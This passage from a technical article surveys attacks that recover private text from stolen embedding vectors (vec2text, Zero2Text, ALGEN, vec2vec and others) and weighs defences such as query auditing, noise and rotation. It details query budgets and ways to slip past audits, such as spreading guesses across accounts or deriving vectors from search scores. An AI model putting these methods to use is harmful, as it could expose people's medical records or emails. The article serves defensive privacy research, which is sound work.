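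The companies are also describing their competitors, and they publish conclusions without the logs outsiders would need to check them. The attributions may well be right, but the published accounts make it hard to judge how much query monitoring contributed compared with payment records, network data and tips from other companies.

An embedding provider could use the same payment and network evidence, but the other measures would be less useful to it. A customer embedding a large archive may legitimately send millions of texts in a few days, so high volume is weaker evidence of abuse than it is for a chatbot. Anthropic's most robust measure is to hide Claude's reasoning while still selling the answers. An embedding provider has no obvious equivalent, because it has to return the vector that the attacker wants.

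## What queries does an attacker need to recover text from embeddings?

Some attacks that recover text from stolen vectors use millions of queries before they recover anything, others use thousands for each text, and a few use none but usually recover less.

A query here means one text sent to the encoder. A single request to a hosted encoder can often carry many texts. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) sent texts to Mistral's encoder in batches of 100, so a million queries took 10,000 requests.

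### Training first, then checking each guess

The best-known attack is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. In the first phase, the attacker sends the encoder many public texts and keeps the vectors. Morris and colleagues used 5 million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens (about 24 words). They then trained a language model, the inverter, to reconstruct a text from its vector. The inverter gets roughly two-thirds of the words right, but almost never the whole text.

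The attacker therefore trains a second model, the corrector. The inverter guesses each training passage from its vector, and the attacker embeds the guess. The corrector receives the guess, its vector, the real passage's vector and the difference between the two vectors, and learns to write text closer to the real passage. Embedding the guesses takes about one more query per training passage.

In the second phase, the attacker turns to the stolen vectors:

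1. The inverter turns a stolen vector into a first guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets its vector.
3. The corrector compares that vector with the stolen one and rewrites the guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vectors match or stop getting closer.

Different texts rarely have the same vector, so a perfect match tells the attacker that the guess is right. Morris and colleagues give an example in which the hidden text is a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass:

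| Round | Similarity to the stolen vector | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |

The third guess has every fact right and lacks only a comma after "August".

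The number of queries per text depends on how widely the attacker searches. With one guess per round, the attack recovered 41% of texts exactly in 50 rounds, or about 50 queries, and did almost as well in 20 rounds. In a wider search, called beam search, the attacker keeps up to eight promising guesses and writes eight corrections of each, which gives 64 texts to embed in every round. This raised exact recovery to 92% in 50 rounds, or about 3,200 queries.

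The attack reached that 92% under favourable conditions. The texts were short and came from the same source as the training passages, and the encoder was GTR, an older model that anyone can download. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the attack recovered 61% of 32-token texts exactly, but only 8% of texts that averaged 81 tokens. It still recovered most of the words in the longer texts, with a token F1 of 84 out of 100. Token F1 combines the share of recovered words that are correct with the share of original words recovered. On 128-token news articles, a kind of text the attack had not been trained on, token F1 was about 52.

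An attacker may not need the exact text. Morris and colleagues also tried to recover the first 32 tokens of clinical notes, which contained invented names in place of the real ones. They recovered only 26% of these passages exactly, but 89% of the full names.

The training queries are cheap. At OpenAI's prices in 2023, embedding 5 million passages of 70 tokens cost $35.

### The same attack on newer commercial encoders

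Elaasar and Lopes retrained vec2text for GTR and two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They trained on MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million short web passages, and allowed at most five corrections with one guess at a time. An attacker using these settings needs at most six queries per stolen vector.

They tested 800 texts of each kind, all between 60 and 80 characters long, or about a dozen words. The table gives the share that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces:

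| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same instructions, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Snippets of computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The 47.4% is high for so few queries, but the health texts are requests that people might type into a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine", rather than medical records. Many probably follow common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete from a few clues. The 14.4% for Wikipedia passages is probably a better guide to ordinary prose. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between encoders may be due to chance.

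Elaasar and Lopes recovered more text from the embeddings of OpenAI's newer commercial encoder than from those of GTR, an older free one, in every category. They tried only one attack and the encoders differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's encoder is inherently less private. Its vectors do have 1,536 numbers, twice as many as GTR's, which leaves more room for detail.

Elaasar and Lopes don't report how many queries they sent. The 8.8 million figure is the number of passages in the collection, but the corrector also needed embeddings of the inverter's guesses. With one guess per passage, the total would be about 17.5 million embeddings. Training both models for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics cards. After that, attacking each additional stolen vector takes almost no extra effort.

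### Checking guesses without training

Zero2Text avoids the training queries. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), who present it in *Zero2Text*, start from two things that an attacker can download: a language model, which already knows what plausible sentences look like, and a small encoder that runs on the attacker's own machine. The attack builds the hidden text from left to right:

1. The language model proposes up to 1,000 varied ways to continue the text by one token.
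2. The attacker's own encoder turns each candidate into a vector.
3. A projection, which is a table of numbers, converts these vectors into estimates of what the victim's encoder would return.
4. The attacker ranks the candidates and sends only the most promising to the victim's API.
5. The attacker uses the returned vectors to improve the projection, then ranks all the candidates again.
6. The ten best partial texts go forward to the next token, up to a length of 32.

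The first token is different because no projection exists yet. The attacker sends 150 candidates to the API to get one started.

The projection saves queries because it lets the attacker judge hundreds of candidates after sending only some of them. The attacker fits it by ridge regression:

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀV

Each row of E is the attacker's own vector for a text they have sent to the API, and the matching row of V is the vector the API returned for that text. I is the identity matrix. The constant λ, here 0.1, keeps the numbers in W small so the fit doesn't depend too heavily on a few examples.

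Suppose each vector is a single number, and the attacker's encoder gives two texts the values 1 and 2 while the victim's gives them 3 and 6. The formula then gives W = (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) / (1² + 2² + 0.1) = 2.94. For a third text with a local value of 1.5, the attacker predicts 1.5 × 2.94 = 4.41 without sending the text to the victim's encoder. If that encoder always triples the local value, the correct value is 4.5.

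The ranking combines two scores:

score = Z(plausibility) + c × Z(similarity)

Plausibility is how likely the next token is under the language model, and similarity is how close the candidate's estimated vector is to the stolen one. Z puts both on the same scale. The weight c is the average similarity between the projection's estimates and the vectors the API returned. While the projection is still inaccurate, c is low, so the attacker relies more on the language model.

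Zero2Text needed 2,180 queries per text on average. The attacker sends a fifth fewer candidates with each token added to the text. In the same test, vec2text needed 3,144 queries per text, which matches 8 first guesses plus 49 rounds of 64. Zero2Text's queries are also much shorter, since it sends most of them when the sentence has only a few words. It used about 14,000 tokens per text, compared with 83,000 for vec2text. At the 2023 price, either attack would cost less than a cent per text.

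Kim and colleagues measured the quality of recovered text mainly with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. If the original is "the invoice is overdue" and the attacker recovers "the invoice was overdue", three of the four words match in order, so the score is 75 out of 100. Against text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored about 26 on both web passages and medical papers, while vec2text scored about 8.

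The comparison strongly favours Zero2Text, because Kim and colleagues gave vec2text only 1,000 training pairs instead of the 5 million that Morris and colleagues used. Vec2text's corrector had learned so little that its thousands of queries hardly changed the result. The test still shows that Zero2Text works better for an attacker who can't collect millions of vectors in advance.

A ROUGE-L score of 26 usually means a loose paraphrase. In one example, the original describes BACnet as a communication protocol for building automation and the heating and ventilation industry. Zero2Text recovered the name BACnet and its use in building automation, but added that it is the most widely used protocol in the building industry. A better local encoder raised the score on web passages from 26 to 29, and a larger language model generally helped too. Kim and colleagues' main tests used a language model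 with only 0.6 billion parameters, so an attacker with better models could probably recover text more accurately.

Zero2Text suits an attacker with a few valuable vectors better than one with a whole database. Recovering one text takes 2,180 queries instead of millions. Recovering 10,000 texts takes about 21.8 million queries, whereas Elaasar and Lopes's version would need about 17.5 million for training and 60,000 for recovery.

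*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a similar attack called ZSInvert. It also uses a language model to extend a text one token at a time, but it has no projection, so the attacker must embed every candidate. The language model proposes 30 continuations for each of 30 partial texts, and the attacker keeps the 30 candidates whose vectors are closest to the stolen one. The attacker then gives the best result back to the language model with the instruction to "write a sentence similar to" it, and searches again. A separate correction model combines the attempts into a final version. Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model once, on recovered versions of 400 documents, and it worked on encoders it had not been trained on.

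The ZSInvert paper says its method needs far fewer queries than vec2text but gives no count, and its settings imply a very large number. After the first token, each step requires 30 × 30 = 900 embeddings, so one search for a 32-token text needs about 28,000. The paper used nine rounds on web passages, or about 250,000 embeddings per text. At that rate, ZSInvert needs fewer queries than training vec2text only if the attacker wants fewer than about 20 to 40 texts.

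The high query count didn't matter in the tests, because anyone can download all four encoders. Recovering a web passage took 90 seconds on one graphics card. An attacker querying a paid API would have good reason to prefer Zero2Text.

ZSInvert's token F1 on web passages was between 50 and 60. Zhang and colleagues also attacked emails from the energy company Enron and asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original. GPT-4 answered yes for 82% to 92% of the emails. This test is easy to pass, and the reconstructions are often garbled. One email offering congratulations on a promotion to managing director became a jumble of words that still included "congratulations", "promotion" and "MD".

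### Training without checking

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that sends no queries during recovery. The attacker first embeds 2 million public texts and trains a model on the results. To recover a text, the model starts with the stolen vector and 32 blanks. It predicts all the missing tokens at once, then revises them over about eight passes. In some versions, it blanks out the tokens to which it gave the lowest probabilities and predicts them again.

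The attacker never finds out whether the recovered text's vector matches the stolen one, so errors go uncorrected. Xiao reports that the models predicted 76% to 81% of tokens correctly, but warns that these figures come from the training data and don't measure performance on new texts. The best exact-recovery rate was 13.1%. Xiao's web page about the work presents the 81% as a key result without the warning about training data. Xiao also argues there that the attack is practical against an API with rate limits, because the attacker needs the API only to prepare training data.

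ALGEN needs far fewer training examples. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, divide the problem into a large part that has nothing to do with the victim and a small part that does. The attacker first takes 150,000 public texts, embeds them with an encoder of their own, and trains a generator to turn those vectors back into text. The attacker then needs only a way to convert the victim's vectors into their own format, which takes a few texts whose victim vectors they know. The conversion is

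W = (VᵀV)⁻¹ VᵀA

where V holds the victim's vectors for those texts and A holds the attacker's own vectors for the same texts. This is nearly the same calculation as in Zero2Text, but without λ and in the opposite direction. The attacker multiplies each stolen vector by W and gives the result to the generator.

An attacker can get known pairs of text and embedding from a leak or from the API. The same pairs can be reused for every vector in the database, so a thousand queries would be enough to attack a million stolen vectors.

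Chen and colleagues emphasise that one known pair is enough for a "partially successful" attack, but the evidence for this is weak. With one pair, the attack scored about 10 on ROUGE-L, compared with about 7 for random vectors. The score rose above 20 with 30 pairs, and to about 41 with 1,000 pairs for two OpenAI encoders. The generator limits the score, since it reached only 54 even on the attacker's own vectors.

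The attack is also much weaker when the stolen texts differ from those the attacker trained on. For text-embedding-ada-002, Chen and colleagues' score fell to 19 on a different collection of texts. Kim and colleagues got scores of 14 to 15 when they tested ALGEN on web passages and medical papers embedded with newer OpenAI encoders. At that level, the attacker may learn the general topic, but many of the recovered details will probably be invented.

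An older attack, described in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024), assumes that the attacker can't use the encoder but has a leak of 8,000 texts with their vectors. The attacker trains a small adapter on top of a free encoder until its vectors resemble the leaked ones. During training, a third network classifies vectors as leaked or imitated, and the attacker adjusts the adapter until the network can't distinguish them. The attacker can then use this private imitation of the victim's encoder to embed as many other texts as they want and train a text generator.

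ROUGE-L was only 10 to 22, depending on the encoder and the kind of text. On a set of Wikipedia-based questions and answers, it fell from 19 to 14 when the leak contained 500 pairs instead of 8,000. Specific facts were easier to extract than whole sentences. In a test on clinical notes, Huang and colleagues identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80% to 99% accuracy. Kim and colleagues got much lower ROUGE-L scores of 5 to 7 with this method, but they gave it only 1,000 pairs and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of text.

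### No queries and no known texts

Recovering text is hardest when an attacker has only a stolen database of vectors, with no matching texts and no access to the encoder. A method called vec2vec needs neither the texts nor the encoder, although *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) concludes from its summary of text-recovery attacks that they all need either the encoder or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors.

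*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) starts from the observation that different encoders arrange texts in similar ways. If one encoder places "The invoice is overdue" near "Payment has not arrived" and far from "The cat is asleep", another good encoder will probably do the same, even though the numbers in its vectors are different. With enough vectors, an attacker can align the two arrangements without knowing what any of the stolen vectors represents.

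The attacker picks a familiar encoder, embeds a large number of public texts with it, and trains a network to translate between the stolen vectors and the familiar ones. The training has several goals:

- A second network should be unable to distinguish the translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector into the other format and back should return the original.
- Two vectors that were similar before translation should still be similar afterwards.

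None of these goals requires a matching pair. After training, the attacker can run the familiar encoder on their own hardware and use any inversion method that works on it.

The method needs many stolen vectors. Jha and colleagues tested how often a translated vector landed closer to the right text's vector than to any of the 8,191 others in the test. For one pair of encoders, the results were:

| Stolen vectors used for training | Translations closest to the right text |
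|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 1 million | 92% |

A law firm's archive could easily supply 50,000 vectors, especially if the firm splits each document into passages. A small clinic's database might not.

Jha and colleagues then used a version of Zhang and colleagues' method to turn translated vectors into text. For the best pairs of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed some information about 80% of 50 Enron emails. The text was rough, and an email announcing that an expense report was ready for approval came back as a fragment about an upcoming "expense statement". Other reconstructions revealed names, dates and lunch orders.

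These tests were easier than a real theft in one respect, because the texts behind the million training vectors from the victim's encoder and the attacker's public texts were both based on Wikipedia. The tests used emails only at the end. An attacker who had stolen only email vectors would have to align them with public texts on other subjects, and the two arrangements of vectors might match less well. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and used the best attempt. On medical records, the share of translations that landed closest to the right record ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair of encoders.

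### How the attacks compare

The attacker needs the stolen vector in every case. "Queries" includes any use of the victim's encoder, even on a downloaded copy.

| Attack | Queries before recovery | Queries per recovered text | Other access needed | Quality of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text, Morris and colleagues | 5 million, plus the embedded guesses | About 50, or up to about 3,200 with beam search | None | 92% exact for short Wikipedia texts (GTR); 61% for short web texts (OpenAI) |
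| vec2text, Elaasar and Lopes | About 8.8 million, plus the embedded guesses | At most 6 | None | 47% exact for short health instructions and 14% for Wikipedia passages (OpenAI) |
| Zero2Text | None | 2,180 | A language model and a local encoder | ROUGE-L of about 25 (OpenAI) |
| ZSInvert | None | About 250,000, estimated from its settings | A language model and a correction model | Token F1 of 50 to 60 |
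| Diffusion, Xiao | 2 million | None | None | At best 13% exact |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000, or none if pairs have leaked | None | 1 to 1,000 known pairs, and a local encoder | ROUGE-L of about 41 with 1,000 pairs, or 14 to 19 on unfamiliar text (OpenAI) |
| Transfer attack, Huang and colleagues | None | None | 8,000 leaked pairs, and a local encoder | ROUGE-L of 10 to 22 |
| vec2vec | None | None | At least 50,000 or so stolen vectors, and a local encoder | Some information about up to 80% of emails |

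The query counts are fairly comparable, but the results in the last column are not, because they use different measures. Exact recovery is much stricter than the others, since one wrong comma counts as failure. Asking a language model whether anything leaked is much more lenient. On the Enron emails, ZSInvert's reconstructions from one encoder had a token F1 of only 22, yet GPT-4 judged that 92% of them leaked information.

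Differences in the test texts can also affect the results more than the choice of attack. Changing the subject matter cut ALGEN's ROUGE-L score by half or more, and using texts of about 81 tokens instead of 32 cut vec2text's exact recovery rate from 61% to 8%. Nearly all the results cover texts of at most 128 tokens, while companies often embed passages several times as long. None of these studies tested whether an attacker could recover a full page.

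Kim and colleagues ran four of the attacks on the same texts and encoders but limited the other three to 1,000 training pairs. An attacker with a larger budget or a downloadable encoder has no such limit.

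## Can auditing or blocking queries prevent embedding inversion?

An audit can hinder embedding inversion only if the attacker has to send queries to somebody who is watching. That depends on what the attacker has access to:

| What the attacker can use | What an audit could see during training | What an audit could see during recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen vectors and a downloaded encoder | Nothing | Nothing |
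| Stolen vectors and the encoder's API | From no queries to millions of varied texts | From no queries to thousands of related texts per vector |
| Only a search system built on the vectors | Usually nothing | Every search |

Morris and colleagues, Elaasar and Lopes, and Kim and colleagues did not run a detector on the queries their attacks send. The predictions below about what an audit would catch are therefore inferences from the attacks' settings and from tests of detectors on other kinds of traffic.

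### Encoders that anyone can download

When an encoder's weights are public, the attacker can run the whole attack on their own machine, even if the victim paid a company to run the encoder.

The attack is also fast. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) ran vec2text against GTR, a downloadable encoder, on a single graphics card. One round of correction took about 31 milliseconds per text, so an attacker could process a million stolen vectors in under nine hours.

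The attack tested in *Ghost Vectors* requires knowing which encoder made the vectors. The paper argues otherwise, because text recovered from GTR vectors still resembled the originals when compared using three other encoders. That shows the recovered text has roughly the right meaning, but not that the attack works on another encoder's vectors. On OpenAI vectors, the same attack scored only 2 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, compared with 21 on GTR vectors. Keeping the encoder's name secret is still weak protection, because the vectors' number of dimensions narrows the choice and vec2vec works without knowing the encoder.

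### Collecting training pairs through an API

If only the provider can run the encoder, a vec2text attacker starts by embedding millions of texts. Rate limits vary between providers and between customers, so the limits in this table are invented. It shows how long Elaasar and Lopes's 8.8 million passages would take, assuming 70 tokens per passage:

| Limit on each account | One account | Ten accounts |
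|---|---|---|
| 10,000 texts a day | 880 days | 88 days |
| 1 million texts a day | 9 days | 21 hours |
| 1 million tokens a minute | 10 hours | 1 hour |

These times roughly double if the attacker also embeds the inverter's guesses.

The strictest limit would delay an attacker with one account by more than two years, but it would delay a law firm with 8.8 million passages to index by just as long. Under a limit that such a firm could accept, the attacker would finish in hours or days. An attacker using ALGEN needs at most 1,000 known pairs and could collect them within a day under any of the three limits.

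During training, Elaasar and Lopes's software processed about 372 passages a second with OpenAI's encoder, or all 8.8 million in 6.6 hours. This rate isn't a measure of OpenAI's limit, since the software was also training a model and may have reused stored vectors. When Mistral's API failed to answer, the program waited between 4 seconds and 2 minutes and tried again, up to 50 times. These delays added at most a few hours to a run that took days. Whatever monitoring the two companies had didn't stop the researchers from finishing, but it's not known whether either company was looking for this kind of traffic.

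A provider auditing the texts themselves would also struggle to identify an attacker, because a customer indexing an archive sends the same kind of varied, well-written passages. The provider could check for well-known public collections such as MS MARCO, but this would also flag developers, who routinely embed those collections to test their search systems. An attacker could avoid the check by choosing less familiar texts.

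The queries used to build the corrector's training data may be easier to detect. After embedding the real passages, the attacker embeds a flawed guess at each one. In Morris and colleagues' training data, the guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the real passages. A detector that stores past queries for long enough could flag millions of new texts that each closely resemble an earlier one. However, a firm that embeds a revised version of its archive produces a similar pattern, and if the detector checks each account separately, the attacker can avoid it by sending the guesses from a second account.

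### What blocking follow-up queries would achieve

Suppose a provider could recognise and refuse every follow-up query without ever making a mistake. The attacker would still have the inverter's first guess, which needs no queries once training is over. Morris and colleagues' results by number of correction rounds show what the attacker would lose:

| Encoder and text length | Measure | No guesses sent | 1 round | 20 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
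|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | Token F1 | 67 | 80 | 96 | 99 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | Exact recovery | 0% | 0% | 40% | 92% |
| OpenAI, 32 tokens | Token F1 | 61 | 77 | 87 | 96 |
| OpenAI, 32 tokens | Exact recovery | 0% | 5% | 15% | 61% |
| OpenAI, 81 tokens | Token F1 | 54 | 68 | 78 | 84 |
| OpenAI, 81 tokens | Exact recovery | 0.6% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 8.0% |

A perfect block would almost eliminate exact recovery, but the attacker would still get more than half of the words. The block would protect names much better. On clinical notes, the attacker's first guess contained the patient's or doctor's full name 11% of the time, compared with 89% after correction. That guess still included 40% of first names and 28% of last names.

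An attacker who expected the block could train a corrector that never needs to embed its guesses. Morris and colleagues tested one in an ablation study. After 50 rounds, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for a corrector with access to the encoder (the main results put the latter figure at 41%). This is the nearest available test of a perfect block, and it shows that most of the corrector's exact recoveries depend on feedback from the encoder. However, the corrector was designed around that feedback. Xiao's diffusion attack, which never uses any, reached 13% at best.

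The pattern also holds for other languages. *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) trained vec2text separately on English, French, German and Spanish sentences. The first guess exactly matched at most 1.6% of sentences, while 50 rounds with beam search exactly recovered between 12% (English) and 65% (Spanish).

Blocking helps less when correction adds little to the attack. In *Ghost Vectors*, one round of correction reached 98% of the attack's best score, probably because the passages were much longer than the 32-token texts the corrector was trained on. A provider would have to refuse the first follow-up query to make much difference in that case.

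Short attacks would be difficult for real detectors to catch. Elaasar and Lopes's version sends at most six queries per stolen vector. Six related texts would barely affect Chen, Carlini and Wagner's average over 50 neighbours, and Lee and colleagues' detector needs a group of 15. A text version of PrivMon, which needs only two close matches, could react in time, but it would store only 5,000 queries. An attacker with 10,000 stolen vectors could send the first guess for every vector, then the second guess for every vector, and so on. Successive guesses at the same text would then be 10,000 queries apart. The attacker could also send each round from a different account, so that no account submits two versions of the same text.

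Keeping queries for longer and comparing them across accounts would link guesses that an attacker had spread out, but it would also match many legitimate queries. A law firm's contracts repeat the same clauses with different names, and an editor who changes one word may embed the whole passage again. Refusing those queries would leave gaps in the customer's search index.

Zero2Text should be much easier to recognise. It sends 2,180 queries per text, averaging about six tokens each, and its settings imply that it tries up to 40 next tokens for each partial sentence. The provider would receive hundreds of fragments that begin with the same words and differ only at the end. Some legitimate programs, such as a search box that updates with every keystroke, also embed fragments, but a person typing extends one text instead of trying dozens of endings.

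If the provider blocked these queries, Zero2Text could not fit its projection, but the attacker could fall back on ALGEN, which sends no follow-up queries. In Kim and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ALGEN had a ROUGE-L score of about 14, compared with about 26 for Zero2Text. Morris and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also get round a block by training an imitation of the encoder and sending the guesses to that instead.

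### When the attacker can only search

Some attackers have no stolen vectors and can only type searches into a system built on the vectors, such as the law firm's document search. Elaasar and Lopes exclude attackers who send chosen inputs to the victim's search system, and the other attacks start from a stolen vector. Conclusions about this case therefore rely even more heavily on inference.

If the system shows documents to anyone who searches, the attacker can just read them. Inversion matters when the system hides the text but reveals which documents matched and how closely. The similarity scores may then leak the documents' vectors. For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, so each score gives the attacker one equation for the document's vector.

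For example, suppose each vector has two numbers. A search with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.6 against a hidden document, so the document's first number is 0.6. A search with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96. The second number, b, must satisfy 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × b = 0.96, so b is 0.8. GTR's vectors have 768 numbers, so 768 sufficiently different searches would determine a document's whole vector, if the scores were precise and the attacker knew the vector of each search. The same 768 searches would work for every document the system scored. The attacker could then invert the vectors offline, and an auditor would have seen only 768 unrelated searches.

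The operator can prevent this more reliably by limiting what the system returns. If it gives scores only for the ten best matches, unrelated searches will rarely return the target document. Rounding the scores makes the equations less accurate. The system could also leave the scores out, and most users wouldn't miss them.

With those limits, the attacker has to make guesses that come close to the hidden text, and an audit is most likely to work against this kind of attack. ZSInvert needs only the similarity between each guess and the target, so it could in principle run on search scores, but its settings imply about 250,000 searches per document. Those searches would all go through the operator's own system, probably under a named employee's account, while an ordinary employee might make a few dozen searches a day.

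*Ghost Vectors* describes another possible leak through search. Deleted vectors can remain in the index and slow searches slightly, so someone timing their searches might learn whether the system had removed a record. The measured difference was 1.5 millionths of a second, which ordinary network delays would almost certainly hide.

### Adding noise to the vectors

Because so many attacks send no queries that the defender can see, researchers have also tried to make stolen vectors less useful. The simplest method adds random noise before storing them:

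stored vector = φ(x) + λε

Here φ(x) is the text's original vector, ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and λ controls the amount of noise. Morris and colleagues tested this with GTR and ten rounds of correction. They measured search quality by NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right documents are near the top of the first ten results. BLEU, out of 100, measures how many short word sequences the attacker recovered.

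| Noise (λ) | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Text recovered (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise at λ = 0.01 cut BLEU by 87% and search quality by only 2%. The useful range of λ is narrow because small changes to 768 numbers add up. The noise has a typical length of λ × √768, which is 0.28 at λ = 0.01, while GTR's vectors have a length of 1. At λ = 0.1, the noise is typically 2.8 times as long as the vector and obscures it.

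The result at 0.01 looks weaker when measured by single words. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, used the same amount of noise on ten collections of documents. The attacker's ROUGE-1 score, a measure of word overlap, fell from 69–98 to 36–44, so the attacker still recovered a good part of the vocabulary, though not the phrasing. Morris and colleagues warn that an attacker who trained on noisy vectors might do better, which they didn't test. According to *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models*, this defence protects multilingual encoders less well than English ones.

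Chakraborttii and colleagues conclude that noise fails as a defence, but their results don't fully support this. With λ at about 0.05, ROUGE-L fell from 20.7 to 8.3, but the search found only 56% of the true ten nearest vectors. Even when the noise had destroyed the vectors, ROUGE-L stayed at about 7.3. They treat this as a remaining leak, but it is probably the overlap between any two pieces of ordinary English. By their estimate, acceptable search requires λ below 0.02, and Morris and colleagues' setting of 0.01 meets that requirement. They are right that so little noise gives no meaningful guarantee of differential privacy, since ε would be above 200.

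Local differential privacy adds the noise before the vector leaves the customer's control, with the amount set by a formal privacy budget. Kim and colleagues tested two versions against Zero2Text, using medical papers and text-embedding-3-small. The budget is the total ε divided by the number of values in the vector, so a smaller figure means more noise:

| Budget per value | ROUGE-L, Laplace method | ROUGE-L, Purkayastha method |
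|---|---|---|
| No noise | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1 | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| 0.5 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| 0.25 | 13.8 | 13.5 |

Kim and colleagues present this as a failure, because Zero2Text still does about as well against the strongest setting as ALGEN does on unprotected vectors. But random noise reduced Zero2Text's score to 9.7, which is probably close to what it scores when the vector is useless. If so, the strongest setting removed about three-quarters of what the attack had gained from the vector. Kim and colleagues didn't measure search quality, so their test doesn't show whether this protection is worth any harm it does to search.

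### Training a network to hide the text

Random noise damages both useful and sensitive information, so some defences learn what to change. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a network to add noise of a fixed length. The training rewards noise that keeps the vector close to the original, fools a classifier that detects personal information, and moves the vector towards the centre of a group of similar ones.

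*Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes Eguard, which replaces each vector with a new one. It uses a 24-layer network trained to weaken the statistical link between the text and its vector while preserving performance on tasks such as finding similar questions.

SHAQ, the method in *Shadow Queries*, changes the text that gets embedded but not the encoder. For each document, a language model writes questions that the document could answer, and the database stores the vectors of ten of these questions instead of the document's vector. Users can still find the document by searching for something similar to one of the questions, but an attacker who inverts a stored vector recovers only a question.

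| Defence | Text recovered without it | Text recovered with it | Cost to search or other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCrafter | 32% to 84% exact | Almost none exact | Classification accuracy falls from 86–98.5% to 74.5–79%; search not measured |
| Eguard | Token F1 of 82 to 99 | Token F1 of 3 to 6 | Question-matching accuracy falls from 97–99% to 97–98% |
| SHAQ | ROUGE-1 of 69 to 98 | ROUGE-1 of 21 to 33 | NDCG@10 changes by between −0.075 and +0.038 |

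TextCrafter kept classification more accurate than plain noise did at a similar level of privacy, but that is weak evidence of how well search would work. Its noise had a length of 2.5. If the original vectors had a length of 1, this is nearly as much noise as the random noise that ruined search in Morris and colleagues' test.

Eguard has the best results, and it remained effective when attackers had the protective network. Attackers who trained a new decoder on protected vectors reached a token F1 of about 6, and those who trained a network to undo the protection stayed below 8. The defence worked less well on encoders it wasn't trained on, so each encoder would need its own version.

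None of these attackers checked their guesses, though, which leaves a serious gap. Search works only if similar texts have similar protected vectors, so an attacker who can run the protected encoder could embed a guess, measure how close it is to the stolen vector, and improve it, as vec2text and ZSInvert do. Keeping the protective network secret would make this harder, because the attacker would have to send guesses through the victim's system, where the victim could audit them.

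SHAQ's figures probably understate the leak, because they count shared words. If a document records a confidential settlement, the stored question might be "How much did the company pay Priya to leave?", which reveals a good deal but shares few words with the original. An attacker who knows about SHAQ can combine several questions about the same document, which raised the average ROUGE-1 from 27 to 34. SHAQ also requires the database to hold ten times as many vectors. Feng, Ma and colleagues shortened the documents to 32 tokens in their main tests, but report that SHAQ also works on documents of varying length.

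### Encrypting the vectors

Ordinary encryption protects the vectors on a stolen disk or backup as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. But the server has to decrypt the vectors to compare them, so encryption doesn't stop someone who has taken control of the running system. Homomorphic encryption would let the server compare vectors without decrypting them, but it usually takes much more computation.

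A defence with less overhead is to rotate all the vectors with a secret matrix T. Rotation doesn't change the similarity between any two vectors, because (Tx) · (Ty) = x · y, so search works as before. When Chakraborttii and colleagues tried this, the attack's ROUGE-L fell from 20.7 to 7.3, the same as for vectors destroyed by noise. Once the attacker had the matrix, the score rose to 21.5. The server needs the matrix to process each search, so an attacker who breaks into the server may find it.

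An attacker may be able to calculate T without breaking in. For vectors of 768 numbers, knowing the rotated vectors of 768 sufficiently different texts would be enough, using nearly the same method that ALGEN uses to convert vectors. Multiplying every vector by a secret number is an even weaker defence because, as Feng, Ma and colleagues point out, an attacker can undo it by rescaling each vector to length 1.

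### Controlling access and deleting properly

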